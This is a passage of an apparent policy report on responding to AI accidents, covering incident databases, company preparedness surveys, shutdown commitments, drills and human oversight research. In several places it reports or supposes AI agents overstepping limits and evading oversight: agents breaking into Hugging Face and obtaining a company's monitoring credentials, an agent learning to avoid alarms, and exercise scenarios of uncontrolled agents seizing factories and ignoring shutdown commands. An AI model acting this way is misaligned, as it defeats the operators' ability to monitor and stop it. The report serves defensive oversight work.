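The list builds on a taxonomy from MIT that sorts 831 measures from 13 published frameworks into 23 kinds. Most are things an organisation can plan, such as audits, staged releases and incident response. The taxonomy did not separately list lawsuits, regulators' orders, compensation or denial, so the researchers added nine kinds of response, seven of them in four new categories. At least one of the new categories appears in 53 to 62 per cent of the records, depending on the database. An operator that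 bases its handling procedure on a standard list of measures may therefore be unprepared for much of what follows an accident that reaches the news.

| Reported response | Share of classified records, lowest to highest database |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police or regulators | 34–45% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system | 20–25% |
| Compensation or limits on sale | 13–16% |
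| Training and support for staff, users or victims | 11–17% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3–4% |

One record can appear in several rows. Restriction and withdrawal share a row because the study has one category for limits on the system itself and another for limits on where people may use it, and both can include a complete stop. The study also has no single category for corrections, so a retrained model, a new content filter and closer monitoring would each get a different label.

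The 20 to 25 per cent is a share of the records with at least one reported response. As a share of all 9,705 entries, it is 14 to 18 per cent. The lower figure is hard to interpret because the model had to return "No mitigation taken" both when an article reported no response and when it did not describe an AI incident, so the other 2,803 entries include both kinds of article.

Outright denial looks rare, with 288 records in all. The true number is probably higher, because journalists seldom write about a company's silence, and under the study's rules a company that fights a lawsuit should count under litigation rather than denial.

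### Three cases and their labels

The chatbot on Air Canada's website told a customer that he could claim the reduced bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline admitted that the chatbot had misled him and said it would update the chatbot, but refused him the refund. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812 and rejected its claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for what it told customers. Popchanovska and colleagues trace the responses in this case, and none of them was a shutdown.

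In 2023, a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, fixed several of the violations and resumed the service that spring. It also said it believed it complied with European data protection law. An incident record labelled "denial" may therefore describe a case in which the company restricted its system while defending itself.

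The news site CNET published AI-written articles that contained factual errors and copied other publishers' phrasing without credit. It later corrected more than half of them, and its parent company paused AI-written articles at CNET and other sites. In January, CNET told staff it would stop using AI to generate articles, but in February it was reportedly preparing to start again.

Neither of the two records about CNET's pause received the restriction label, although such a pause is plainly a restriction. Another record received the label wrongly. It concerned ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons, and it was labeled a restriction because the same article mentioned that Apple had suspended an unrelated news summary tool. In a third case, the label refers to OpenAI's decision to change how ChatGPT answers personal questions and to remind users to take breaks,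 so a "restriction" in these figures can be much milder than switching something off.

The researchers checked the labelling by having two people label 300 records without seeing the model's choices or each other's. The researchers measured agreement by dividing the number of labels two sets had in common by the number that appeared in either, so 1 means identical labels. The two people scored 0.66 against each other, and the model scored 0.76 and 0.81 against them, so the model was at least as consistent as the people. But the model and the people all worked from the names of the categories, without the definitions, and from the model's list of actions instead of the article. They could all agree on a label for Apple's suspension without noticing that it belonged to another accident.

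In a separate check, another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared 375 extracted statements with the original articles and judged 87 per cent of them faithful. Most of the others omitted a qualification or the name of whoever made the claim, which can make a company's assertion read as fact.

### What the databases miss

Every record begins with press coverage. Lawsuits and fines are public and newsworthy, while retraining a model or tightening a filter usually happens out of public view. Popchanovska and colleagues therefore describe their figures as shares of publicly documented responses and warn that legal and financial actions are probably overrepresented.

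Uneven press coverage could greatly distort how often operators appear to stop a faulty system quickly. Suppose operators switch off the system within minutes in 60 of 100 accidents, and the press covers one in 20 of these because few people notice them. The other 40 last longer, and the press covers half. The databases then contain three accidents with a quick stop and 20 without, so operators appear to have acted quickly 13 per cent of the time when the true figure is 60 per cent. Quick stops could also be over-represented, since a popular product that disappears overnight makes news. Nobody can say which effect is stronger without knowing how many accidents go unreported.

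Using only the first article is also a problem because it often appears before the organisation has finished responding, so the data may miss a withdrawal announced a week later. The researchers also left in duplicates across the three databases, so one accident can count up to three times. Some articles contain only promises, and the researchers counted announced measures the same way as those carried out.

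Most importantly, the data don't show whether a response worked. Air Canada's promise to update its chatbot would be recorded the same way even if the chatbot had repeated its wrong answer the next day. Popchanovska and colleagues leave effectiveness to later work and suggest linking responses to recurrence, the duration of harm and recovery time. Those are the right measures, but most news articles don't include them. Operators would have to report when they detected, contained and ended each accident, and whether the same fault recurred.

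For now, an operator can use the databases to check its procedure for gaps. If more than a third of publicised accidents involve a court, the police or a regulator, the procedure needs to specify who talks to them and who preserves the evidence they will ask for. An operator can't use the databases to decide between a rollback and a shutdown.

### What AI companies say they have

Surveys can cover preparations that are not reported in the news. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compares AI companies on a set of indicators, including one on serious incident reporting. Its November 2025 comparison draws on published documents and the companies' answers to a survey.

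| Company | Own framework for reporting serious incidents | Promise to warn a government about a dangerous model | Emergency measures listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None found | Yes, if a model needs protections above its "ASL-2" level | None |
| OpenAI | None found | None found | Global rollback, limits on functions, response plans, on-call staff |
| Google DeepMind | None found | "Aims" to share information if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public | None |
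| Meta | None found | None found | None |
| xAI | None found | None found | None |
| DeepSeek | Chinese reporting rules apply | None listed | None |
| Z.ai | Chinese reporting rules apply | 24-hour contact protocol with agencies | Rollback within 12 hours, limits on functions, response plan, live drill |
| Alibaba Cloud | Chinese reporting rules apply | None listed | None |

Some of the survey is out of date because the publication requirement in California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, two months after the survey. The entries for the Chinese companies mostly describe legal duties to remove and report unlawful content, which would help little if an agent deleted someone's files.

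Anthropic and OpenAI also publish regular reports on misuse of their models, and the institute lists eight from OpenAI between February 2024 and October 2025. These show that OpenAI looks for abuse and closes accounts. They are weak evidence about accidents in which nobody meant harm, because closing a user's account does not help when the model is at fault.

In its survey response on emergencies, OpenAI wrote that it could roll back a model worldwide and restrict functions such as tool use, and that it had escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations. As proof that it could roll back a model, it cited its reversal of the GPT-4o update that had made the model flattering. That is better evidence than a drill because OpenAI did it under pressure and published the timeline. But the rollback took about 24 hours and involved a public product with a known earlier version. In June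 2026, OpenAI's on-call responders let an internal evaluation continue after an alarm, so having people on call did not guarantee that they would stop it.

Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, reported that it could roll back any deployed model worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the previous year, including on models used only inside the company. It also said it had tested its ability to restrict functions, run at least one full live drill, and written a plan with a trigger, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. If this is accurate, Z.ai was better prepared on paper than any other company in the comparison. However, the list gives no date, scenario or result for the drill, and the statement comes from the company itself. An outsider may therefore learn more from OpenAI's actual 24-hour rollback than from Z.ai's reported capability.

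### The grades of July 2026

A later edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies. Seven outside experts graded them on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

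There is no separate grade for emergency response. Serious incident reporting is one of ten indicators under "information sharing", where Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+, and the other companies a D or D-. A company could earn a good grade there by publishing its system prompts and signing voluntary commitments. The edition also added an indicator on how companies handle major safety incidents, but grouped it with watermarks, privacy and military use. Each reviewer could weigh the indicators differently, so readers can't infer from a grade how well a company responds to incidents.

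A company's grade can be a poor guide to its ability to respond to incidents. The reviewers credited Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure" but still gave it a D-, partly because it had published no safety framework. That penalty is fair in an index that values transparency, but a customer who wants to know how fast Z.ai could withdraw a faulty model would learn more from its survey answer than from its grade.

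The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the grades do not reflect OpenAI's handling of the accident or Anthropic's later discovery of its own incidents.

### Commitments to stop a model

Most written commitments about stopping concern the development of models with dangerous abilities. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of policies as of 2025, summarises Anthropic's as allowing the company to delay a model's deployment or limit its further training. A policy that only allows a pause leaves the decision open until a pause is needed.

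According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since diluted or dropped these pledges to pause on their own when a model approached a danger threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have a lasting replacement for it.

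Companies have a serious argument for the condition. If a careful developer pauses alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the danger may be no smaller. This argument applies to a months-long pause in training new models, but it has little force when a model already in service is harming people, because switching that model off reduces the harm whatever competitors do. A company could therefore make its development pauses conditional and still promise to stop a harmful service unconditionally. Customers might leave during the outage, but companies should not present that commercial loss as a safety argument.

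The reviewers also found it unclear who could order a stop. At Google DeepMind, they could not tell which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives. They urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. xAI had no procedure for deciding what to do about deployment when a danger threshold was crossed. A threshold cannot stop a deployment if nobody is assigned to act on it, much as Knight Capital's $2 million account limit blocked no orders.

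The companies' calls in 2026 for an option to jointly pause development had similar gaps. The institute points out that the companies did not define what would start or end a pause, or who would judge whether those conditions had been met.

Microsoft's September 2026 draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct puts human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task, according to THE Journal's article *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

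Such a rule is useful because every other control is more reliable when the model does not resist. But it describes the behaviour Microsoft wants, which training may not produce. The code also doesn't cover what an operator needs to know during an accident, such as who may order a stop and how long it will take. It should only supplement a stop mechanism outside the model.

### Missing, unpublished and untested plans

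People often treat three different findings as if they meant the same thing.

Only someone with access to a company can establish that it has no emergency response plan. The SEC could say that Knight Capital had no procedure for disconnecting a malfunctioning router because it had investigated the firm. A survey of public documents cannot support such a statement.

A search of public documents can show only that a company has published no plan, not that it has none. The entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) reads "No public control plan found." In the November 2025 indicator on incident reporting, "no information found" about Anthropic or Meta does not rule out a duty roster at either company. Z.ai had no published framework but reported a detailed plan. Readers who take "none found" to mean "none exists" will be wrong about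 some companies, though a company that doesn't answer when asked is responsible for the suspicion that it has no plan.

Finally, a company may have a published plan that nobody has tested. SB 53's publication requirement will lead to more of these. Outsiders can check a published plan for missing parts, such as a deputy or a time limit, but they can't tell from it whether staff would follow it. Cruise had a playbook for its most serious accidents, but its team reportedly abandoned it on the night of such an accident.

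A company without an emergency plan has to write one, a company with a secret plan has to decide what it can disclose, and a company with an untested plan has to run a drill. Publishing an untested plan more widely would not help. A hospital choosing between two suppliers should therefore ask each of them for the plan, the date it was last used or rehearsed, and how long it took to stop the system.

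### Whether response plans should be secret

Companies have good reasons to keep parts of a plan private. If the retailer in the earlier example announced that its alarm goes off at four wrong refunds in a sample of 20, fraudsters could try to keep their false claims below that level. Publishing the names and phone numbers of the people who can stop payments would help anyone trying to impersonate or distract them. A published plan may also end up in the training data of future models, and an agent that has learned which actions set off an alarm might avoid them.

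Another reason for lawyers to be cautious is that a court or regulator can hold a company to a published promise to stop a system within an hour. The company may respond by publishing something vaguer or, worse, by also giving its own staff a vaguer plan.

These reasons justify withholding details, but not the whole plan. The retailer could state that it can stop all automated refunds within ten minutes of an alarm, that the shift manager has the authority to order this, and that it last tried this in March. That would tell a fraudster almost nothing useful, while customers, insurers and regulators could compare the ten-minute figure with other retailers' figures and with what happened in the next accident. OpenAI has already published a 30-minute limit for dismissing an alert before it expects a pause, which suggests that companies can disclose such limits.

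Keeping a response plan secret also protects less than it seems to. During the July accident, OpenAI's agents searched the company's systems and obtained credentials for its monitoring tool without needing a published plan. A stop mechanism that depends on secrecy is also fragile because employees leave and documents leak.

A company can give the sensitive parts of its plan to a regulator or an independent auditor in confidence. The auditor could then publish a short statement that the plan names a decision maker, covers internal systems and passed a test on a given date. The company must not be able to pressure the auditor, and the institute's reviewers complained that frontier companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack independent audits. Without such an auditor, a company that keeps everything secret is asking the public to trust a plan that no outsider has seen. The legal concern is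 also valid, but a company afraid to publish a one-hour limit probably doubts it could meet that limit, and its customers would want to know that before an accident.

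## How the procedure and the stop are tested

The only way for an operator to find out whether it can stop a system within ten minutes, as it has promised, is to try. Simpler checks are still worth doing first, because a rehearsal is of little use if the plan doesn't name anyone to lead the response.

### Six kinds of test

| Test | What it can reveal | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the documents | Missing parts, such as a deputy or a time limit | Whether anyone knows the plan or would follow it |
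| Interviewing staff | Whether people know their roles and believe they may stop the system | How they would act under pressure |
| Tabletop exercise | Disputed authority, missing information, gaps between teams | Whether the controls work and how long real actions take |
| Demonstration of the stop | Whether the control works, how fast, and what keeps running afterwards | Whether anyone would notice an accident and decide to use it |
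| Announced live drill | Whether the whole response works with real tools, from alarm to fallback | How people respond when they are not expecting an alarm |
| Unannounced live drill | Whether staff notice, answer and act on an ordinary day | How they would handle a different accident or worse conditions |

Tests further down the table generally give stronger evidence, but they do not always replace the earlier ones. For example, an engineer can demonstrate that the stop works perfectly when nobody has asked whether the night shift is allowed to use it.

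Past accidents suggest what each test might have caught. Reading Knight Capital's documents would have shown that it had no procedure for disconnecting a malfunctioning router. Interviews with its staff might have revealed that they generally didn't read the emails that warned of the fault. Cruise's playbook would probably have passed a document review, but a live drill could have shown that it was too laborious to use.

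Interviews work best when the assessor questions people separately. If the retailer's shift manager thinks the duty analyst may pause payments without approval, but the analyst thinks the manager must approve it, separate interviews can reveal this serious fault within an hour.

A demonstration has to check that the system stopped, as well as that the command was carried out. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. An assessor who checked only that the grid supply was off would have recorded a successful shutdown both times.

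When staff know the date of a drill, they can reread the plan, check their passwords and put the most experienced people on shift. The drill then shows how well the organisation responds at its best. A team that fails an announced drill does not need a surprise drill yet.

An unannounced drill tests how staff respond without warning, but any live exercise can do harm. Test data may stay in use afterwards, as happened at Knight Capital in 2011, and staff may mistake a real accident for a drill. A retailer testing its automated refund system could reduce both risks by marking every test order, agreeing on a phrase that ends the exercise immediately, and telling staff to treat all alarms as real. A short pause in refunds does little harm, but a hospital can't switch off the system that sorts emergency patients just for a test. It could test one ward at a time with extra nurses present, although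 staff would then know it was a drill.

### Turning a requirement into a check

A requirement like "the operator can intervene manually and shut down" is too vague for an assessor to judge whether a system meets it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of American experts, concludes that machine learning in safety-critical systems still needs new testing methods. Among the Chinese standards described earlier, the Sichuan association's test of an emergency interruption comes closest to a usable check, but it sets no time limit.

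The following table is an illustration for the retailer's refund agent. Its wording does not come from GB/T 42888-2023 or any other standard.

| Part of the requirement | Evidence requested | Test performed | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone may act | Duty roster and written permission to pause payments | Call the analyst on a randomly chosen shift and ask who may pause payments | The analyst knows the rule, including when to act alone |
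| A person can override one decision | Records of earlier overrides | Reject one test refund while the agent is processing others | The rejected refund never reaches the payment ledger, and the others continue |
| A person can stop the system | Description of the control and the date of its last test | Order a stop while test refunds are flowing | No refund leaves later than three minutes after the order, or during the next hour |
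| The stop covers pending work | List of queues and scheduled jobs | Approve 20 test refunds and stop the agent before they go out | The retailer holds or cancels all 20 |
| The fallback works | Written rule and staffing plan | Run the fallback for an hour at normal demand | It settles three quarters of requests automatically, and staff keep up with the rest |
| Only the lead may restart | List of accounts that can restore the agent's permission to pay | Try to restart the agent from the duty analyst's account | The system refuses |

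The assessor should choose the shift and time of the test, and read the results from the payment ledger, which the agent cannot alter. The assessor must run the override test while other refunds are in progress, because the approval pauses that Khan tested let actions through under those conditions.

The retailer set the three-minute limit itself. An assessor who accepts any limit an operator proposes could pass a stop that takes all day, so the operator should also have to show what the limit would cost, which here is $1,800 for three minutes at $600 a minute.

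### What a run of successful tests proves

A single passed test shows that the stop can work, but estimating how often it would fail takes more tests than most people expect.

Suppose the stop fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances in another. The probability of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a failure rate is so high that *n* successes would happen less than 5 per cent of the time, the operator can rule out that rate with 95 per cent confidence. The highest rate it cannot rule out is the solution of

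**(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so ***p* is about 3/*n***. The approximation is poor when there are very few tests, so the table uses the exact equation.

| Tests, all successful | The failure rate could still be as high as | Time needed at one test a month | Time needed at one test a night |
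|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 month | 1 night |
| 12 | 22% | 1 year | 12 nights |
| 60 | 5% | 5 years | 2 months |
| 300 | 1% | 25 years | 10 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 years | 8 years |

Sixty tests without a failure support only the claim that the stop fails less than 5 per cent of the time, and it takes about 300 to support a claim of less than 1 per cent. These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. If one of the 60 tests fails, the limit rises to about 8 per cent, and the operator needs 93 tests in total, with no second failure, to bring it back below 5 per cent.

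The retailer can automate some of this testing. Every night, a program could approve a refund to a test account, withdraw the agent's permission to pay and check that no money moves. After ten months without a failure, the retailer would have good evidence that this control works. But it can't call the head of customer operations every night. If it makes 12 surprise calls a year and someone with authority answers each time, the failure rate for that part of the response could still be 22 per cent. The retailer therefore can't use the nightly tests to claim 99 per cent reliability for the whole response.

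Drills are rarely independent either. Suppose an operator runs its 60 tests in batches of five on 12 mornings, and the stop fails only when the login service is down. All five tests on a given morning will succeed or fail together. The operator has tested only 12 sets of conditions, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 22 per cent instead of 5. If engineers first check that everything is running normally, the tests may never include the condition in which the stop fails.

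Staff also learn from each drill, which is a good reason to hold them, but later drills then measure a team with recent practice. In most safety-critical fields, according to the National Academies, manufacturers or operators have to test and certify a system again after changing it. By the same logic, the test count should restart for every part of the stop that a new model or payment provider affects. A retailer that updates its agent every week will never collect 300 nightly tests of one version.

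Tests are hard to make realistic because the conditions that cause an accident may also weaken the response. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked in smaller power cuts but overwhelmed its remote staff during a larger one in San Francisco. For this reason, EU trading rules require the kill function to work at twice the recent peak load. Agents are harder still to test because nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out. A drill can cover only the accidents its planners have imagined. It helps to have an outsider write the scenario and to make someone or something the team relies on unavailable during the drill, such as the shift manager or the company's chat system.

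### Tabletop exercises on AI emergencies

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with companies, government bodies and international partners. The first took place in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. SecurityWeek reports that it lasted four hours and involved more than 50 AI experts. *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (Axios, 2024) reports that, according to participants, a cyberattack on an AI system would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack.

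The second exercise tested a draft of such a playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure organisations that were adding AI to their operations. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the aims of both exercises, which included examining how companies respond to a multi-stage incident and finding weaknesses in response plans. Tabletop exercises are particularly useful for testing a draft, because the writers can still change the plan easily. But these exercises dealt with security incidents and focused largely on sharing information, so they offer little evidence about stopping a faulty system that nobody has attacked.

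Four two-hour exercises in 2025 at RAND, an American research organisation, simulated something closer to an AI accident. Participants played senior officials advising the US president (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). In the first part, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second part, set a week later, participants learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories, with no known motive.

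Participants preferred different, often incompatible responses depending on the cause. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation, but if the agents were acting alone, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They therefore looked for steps that would be right in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. The same reasoning applies to containing an accident before diagnosing it.

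In all four exercises, participants doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of the affected machines. They wanted to know which systems they could stop individually, and they lacked a good list of the infrastructure most in need of protection. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, since a compromised machine might not respond to a shutdown command. They also wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and believed that the government had not yet done the thinking needed to write one.

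These findings are useful as a list of questions that a government should be able to answer. They are weaker evidence of what a government can do, because nobody tried to shut anything down. According to the report, 50 people took part, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. Smith and colleagues also designed the exercises to find out which capabilities and plans participants felt they lacked, so it's unsurprising that participants named some.

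European officials had similar difficulties in a scenario about misuse. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional state-backed model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. Participants had no agreed threshold for calling this a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the model's risks. In the second part, a comparable open-weight model appeared, and the government lost the influence it had held over a single developer.

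A company can have the same problem with thresholds and authority on a smaller scale. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024), on a large general cybersecurity exercise, found that organisations still struggled to link their technical response to their business response. At the retailer, an engineer can cut off payments in two minutes, but someone else has to decide how long customers can wait.

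AI companies hold exercises too, though they publish little about them. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", while Anthropic declined to comment. The industry planning Curi describes is for a public and political backlash after a catastrophe, and focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. It would not help an engineer find every running copy of a model, though it may be sensible for the companies.

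### How quickly drivers take back control

Researchers have measured manual intervention in cars in far more detail than in operations rooms. In a conditionally automated car, the driver may do something else until the car signals the driver to take over. Takeover time runs from that signal to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. One analysis it cites covers 520 takeover cases from earlier studies, with an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds and study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Another covers 1,143 cases reported by four vehicle manufacturers, for which the reviewers calculated an average of 1.14 seconds. The manufacturers' drivers may have been expecting to intervene, in which case their times would be a poor guide to how quickly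 someone watching a film would take over.

Most drivers respond fairly quickly, but some need much longer, so a car designed around the average response time would not give the slower drivers enough time. Many experiments give distracted drivers seven seconds, which some researchers have found too short. The studies in the review recommend between five and 15 seconds, depending on the situation. On average, this is about six seconds longer than a driver needs for the first response. Drivers warned much earlier may take the request for a false alarm.

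*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) reports two simulator experiments in which drivers who took over from the automation needed eight to ten seconds to steer and hold their speed steadily again. Their heart rate and skin conductance took longer to settle. A test that stops timing when the driver first moves the wheel will therefore underestimate how long it takes to regain full control.

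Some cars give drivers too little time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes real-vehicle tests in which two cars issued takeover requests only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving their lane. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 15 metres in that time, but it would travel about 75 metres before an average driver even began to respond. Hardly anyone would manage to take over in time in these situations, even though a company could truthfully claim that drivers can take over from such a car.

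Response times from driving do not apply to an operations room, because a duty analyst has to read an alarm, log in and compare records before doing anything useful. Even within driving, times measured in simulators can differ substantially from those in real cars. Operations rooms probably do share the slow minority of responders and the delay between acting and regaining control, since an analyst who has just woken up or been busy with something else also has to work out what is going on.

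### Whether overseers notice wrong output

Unlike a driver who gets a warning, people reviewing an AI system's output often have no signal that something is wrong. Experiments show that wrong suggestions can mislead even trained people.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They read about 80 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 to 46 per cent, depending on the group, when it was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which correct advice made a correct decision far more likely, while wrong advice lowered accuracy below the level achieved without advice. Researchers call this tendency to defer to a machine "automation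 bias".

Programmers who supervise agents have a similar problem. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. This happened because they made only generic checks, never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect, or misread that evidence when they had it.

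This means that staff who say in an interview that they check everything carefully may be sincere but wrong, and that a drill that begins with an alarm tests only the response to a visible failure. The retailer's agent paid incorrect refunds without any error message, so a realistic drill would have to begin with plausible but incorrect refunds.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) found in an experiment that people reviewing an AI system's suggestions corrected them less often when a correction took extra effort. If an employee can approve a refund with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the retailer should expect too many approvals. Reviewers' attitudes towards AI also predicted their performance better than demographic factors such as age did, so changing reviewers may change the result.

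These laboratory results may not apply directly to working staff. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine of 13 studies, but many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and may have been trying to finish quickly. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence was much weaker or absent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial verification tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI at work is only beginning.

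AI support can also work well in real use. Sánchez reviews a Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 women, in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Their reading workload was 44 per cent lower. The trial measured the combined result of radiologists and AI, not how often radiologists overruled a wrong suggestion, so it doesn't contradict the experiment with 27 radiologists.

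A calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose a reviewer judges 80 per cent of cases correctly when working alone, 95 per cent when a system's suggestion is right, and 30 per cent when the suggestion is wrong.

| | Suggestions that are wrong | Reviewer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system | None shown | 80% |
| Normal operation | 2% | 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 30% = about 94% |
| During the retailer's fault | 30% | 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 30% = about 76% |

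These accuracy figures are invented, but the effect is general. Deferring to a good system improves results in routine use but makes them worse when the system starts to fail. Good routine results therefore can't show that reviewers would protect anyone during an accident.

An operator can measure how often its own staff catch errors by planting some. The retailer could mix wrong refund proposals into the work of the employees who check refunds, and block the planted ones from going out. If employees catch 45 of 60, the catch rate is 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 63 to 84 per cent. Planted errors have to be rare, since people who see one every few minutes will look harder than usual. At one planted error per 100 cases, the test takes 6,000 reviews, or about ten hours' work for each of 30 employees at three minutes per review. The retailer should also count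 correct proposals that employees reject. In a randomised trial that Sánchez cites, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning against 74 per cent without it, although the model alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians evidently failed to benefit from many of the model's good answers.

People who are supposed to take over from a system may lose the skill to do so after using it for a long time. In one before-and-after study in the same review, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Other changes could explain some of this fall. Still, a hospital that plans to fall back on its doctors should regularly test how well they work without the system, including those who have rarely done so.

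### Measures of readiness

A drill is much more useful if the operator records the same few measures every time.

| Measure | How to take it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the start of the planted fault to the first alarm a person sees | Starting the clock at the alarm |
| Time to decide | From the alarm to the order to stop | Leaving out calls that nobody answered |
| Time to stop | From the order to the last harmful action in an independent record | Accepting the system's own confirmation |
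| Share of staff reached | Share of people on the roster who answer within five minutes, at random hours | Calling only during office hours |
| Share of planted errors caught | Errors that reviewers reject, divided by all planted errors | Telling reviewers when to expect them |
| Success of the fallback | Share of normal work it completes correctly, for as long as a real outage might last | Ending the test before a backlog builds up |
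| Time to safe return | From the stop until the repaired system has passed its tests and runs at full load | Counting the restart as the return |

The operator should report the slowest decision time from its drills as well as the median, because one very slow drill may barely change the median. Suppose ten drills produce decision times of 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 28 minutes. The median, 3.5 minutes, would cost the retailer $2,100, while the slowest would cost $16,800. The operator should find out why that drill took 28 minutes before trying to speed up the others.

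The share of staff reached can mislead in a similar way. If the lead and the deputy each answer 80 per cent of calls, and their absences are unrelated, at least one will answer 96 per cent of the time. But if they attend the same weekly meeting with their phones off, neither will answer during it. Test calls at random times would eventually reveal this gap, but comparing the two calendars is quicker.

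Targets for these measures can also distort behaviour. A team judged on its time to safe return has a reason to skip the supervised trial and restart early. A return can also prove premature, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. An operator should therefore treat the recorded time as provisional for some weeks and, if the same fault comes back, count the time from the original stop.

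## Proposals for shutdown on government order

A company that has practiced shutting down its AI system can still decide not to do it in an emergency, so several 2026 proposals would let a public official order the shutdown. Officials have sometimes used general powers to halt AI services. In 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the Italian data protection authority, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles took Cruise's driverless cars off the state's roads by suspending the company's permits. Powers written specifically for AI models are newer, and most are still proposals.

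### California's SB 1047

The California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models but left them to decide when to do so. According to its summary, a developer would have needed a written safety and security protocol and the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a covered model.

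The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. A full shutdown meant ending the training and operation of the model and its modified versions, but only those the developer controlled, which excluded copies on other people's computers. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. No official could order a shutdown directly, though the attorney general could have sued for an injunction.

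Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in risky settings, while smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents but does not require a shutdown capability, though by September 2026 he was asking for a kill switch.

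### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

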